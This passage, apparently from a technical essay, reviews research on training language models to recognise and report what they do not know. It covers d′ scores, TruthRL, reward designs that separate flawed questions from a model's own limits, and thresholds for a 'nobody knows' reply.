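The hit rate is the share of correctly answered questions that the model claimed to know, and the false alarm rate is the same share for questions it got wrong. Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a position on a bell curve. Always saying "yes" does not raise a model's d′. After training, Qwen2.5 3B claimed to know the answers to 70.5% of the questions it got right and 31.4% of those it got wrong, which gives a d′ of 1.02, up from 0.29 before training. Across five open models, d′ ranged from 0.04 to 0.64 before training and from 0.89 to 1.02 after.

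Simple agreement between the two replies would have been a misleading measure. Gemini 3 Flash's claims about whether it knew the answer matched its performance on 90.7% of questions, the highest rate of any model tested. But always claiming to know would have matched on 92.7%, and the model's d′ was only 0.68.

Park and colleagues also taught a model invented facts before this training, which used only TriviaQA. The training still made the model better at judging whether it knew the invented facts. This means it had learned more than a list of hard trivia topics, and such a skill should go out of date more slowly than a fixed set of labels. The skill would not help distinguish the question about Euclid's birthday from the one about the lake, because the honest reply to "Do you know the answer?" is "no" for both.

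### Better answers or better judgment

A lower error rate after abstention training does not prove that a model has become better at recognising its ignorance. In *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) separated two possible causes: the model may give fewer wrong answers, or it may get better at choosing which answers to withhold. They studied TruthRL, a reinforcement learning method with rewards of +1, 0 and −1, on three models and three sets of factual questions.

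For comparison, the researchers left the original models unchanged and withheld answers when repeated attempts at a question gave answers with different meanings. They set the cut-off so that both methods answered the same number of questions. The original models had wrongly answered 84.3% of the questions that TruthRL declined and 84.6% of those withheld under the cut-off. TruthRL's advantage came from better answers, with a net gain averaging about 5% of the questions answered. On these datasets, training with the penalty seems to have added no information about the model's gaps beyond what its varying answers already showed.

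Retraining TruthRL with different rewards for abstaining also barely changed how many questions it answered. This is hard to reconcile with Mohamadi and colleagues' experiments, where λ had a strong effect on puzzles and maths, and the same trade-off appeared on medical questions. The reason for the difference is unclear. The formula gives the best policy for a model that can accurately estimate its chances of being right, but a developer cannot assume that training will produce that policy.

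### Rewarding the reason for not answering

Ren and colleagues, who built UA-Bench, used a reward that depends on why an answer is missing. They started from maths problems with known answers and had GPT-5 mini rewrite some of them. Some rewrites removed a necessary condition, so the correct reply was "Data Uncertain". Others kept a unique answer but made the problem extremely hard to solve without a computer, so the correct reply was "Model Uncertain". The training set had 2,852 original problems, 554 with a missing condition and 1,594 hard ones.

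| Problem | Correct answer | "Model Uncertain" | "Data Uncertain" | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | +1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Missing condition | None exists | 0 | +1 | −1 |
| Made extremely hard | Apparently −1 | +1 | −1 | −1 |

Unlike the plain penalty, this reward discourages the model from confusing the two reasons. The model loses a point if it wrongly blames the question, but loses nothing if it wrongly blames itself. This difference seems sensible because a user who is wrongly told that a question is faulty may stop looking for the answer.

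The table gives F1 scores before and after training. "Flawed" covers questions whose correct label is "Data Uncertain", and "own limits" covers answerable questions that the model failed.

| Model and task | Flawed, before | Flawed, after | Own limits, before | Own limits, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, knowledge | 67.6 | 69.0 | 7.6 | 20.7 |
| Qwen3-4B, maths | 68.6 | 68.5 | 23.3 | 53.5 |
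| Qwen3-8B (thinking), knowledge | 60.8 | 71.2 | 35.6 | 54.1 |
| Qwen3-8B (thinking), maths | 47.4 | 66.2 | 18.7 | 60.8 |

Accuracy on answerable questions stayed the same or rose slightly. The improvement on knowledge questions is the most interesting result, because all the training was on maths. The hard rewrites have a recognisable style, with huge ranges of numbers or many required decimal places, which a question about Wikipedia's edit history does not share. The models must have learned something more general about when their own limits are the reason they can't answer.

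Ren and colleagues also trained the 4-billion-parameter model in the usual way, on answerable problems only. Its maths score for recognising flawed questions fell from 68.6 to 21.4, and its score for recognising its own limits from 23.3 to 13.3. This directly supports Kirichenko and colleagues' suspicion that rewarding only correct answers teaches models not to abstain.

The experiment shows that a reward can teach models to name one reason rather than another, but neither reason is that nobody knows the answer. The "Data Uncertain" training problems are missing a condition needed to solve them. SelfAware does include some questions about unsettled science, but its questions appear only in the test.

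The labels for hard problems also have the weakness described earlier, because GPT-5 mini rewrote problems to be too hard for the model, but the researchers do not report checking that the model failed them. The rewrites seem to have come without answers. If so, a model would have lost a point for each one it solved, and a stronger model would have lost more. Testing the model on each hard problem first, and checking its answers against ones computed by a program, would fix this.

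### Separate thresholds

A developer could extend this idea to collective ignorance by giving "nobody knows" its own penalty. Let q be the model's estimate of the chance that nobody knows the answer. Suppose that a true "nobody knows" earns 1, a false one costs μ, and "I don't know" still earns 0. By the same algebra as before, the model should say "nobody knows" only if

q > μ / (1 + μ)

Suppose a model assigns a 70% probability to the claim that nobody has found out why a certain ship sank. With μ = 1, the threshold is 0.5, so the model should say that nobody knows. With μ = 9, the threshold is 0.9, so the model should say only that it does not know. The developer can now set different penalties for a wrong answer and a false "nobody knows". It also becomes useful for the model to represent p and q separately, because a low p no longer determines which reply is best.

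It may be hard to train one model to follow both thresholds. When Mohamadi and colleagues trained a single maths model with the penalty stated in the prompt, its abstention rate varied by only 8 percentage points across penalties, compared with 34 points across separately trained models. The October 2026 comparison by Zhang and colleagues suggests that thresholds outside the model are easier to adjust, and Wagner's separate thresholds for confidence and answerability let Llama give more of its correct answers than a single threshold did. But a threshold on q would need a probe that detects what nobody knows, and no existing probe has been shown to do this.

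A reward that makes the model choose one reply also has a flaw when the model can solve an open problem. "Nobody has published a proof" and "here is a proof" can both be true, but the model can earn a reward for only one of them. Scoring the claims separately, the first against a dated record and the second with a proof checker, would avoid this. A model that correctly reported the cycle double cover conjecture as open and then proved it would earn both rewards.
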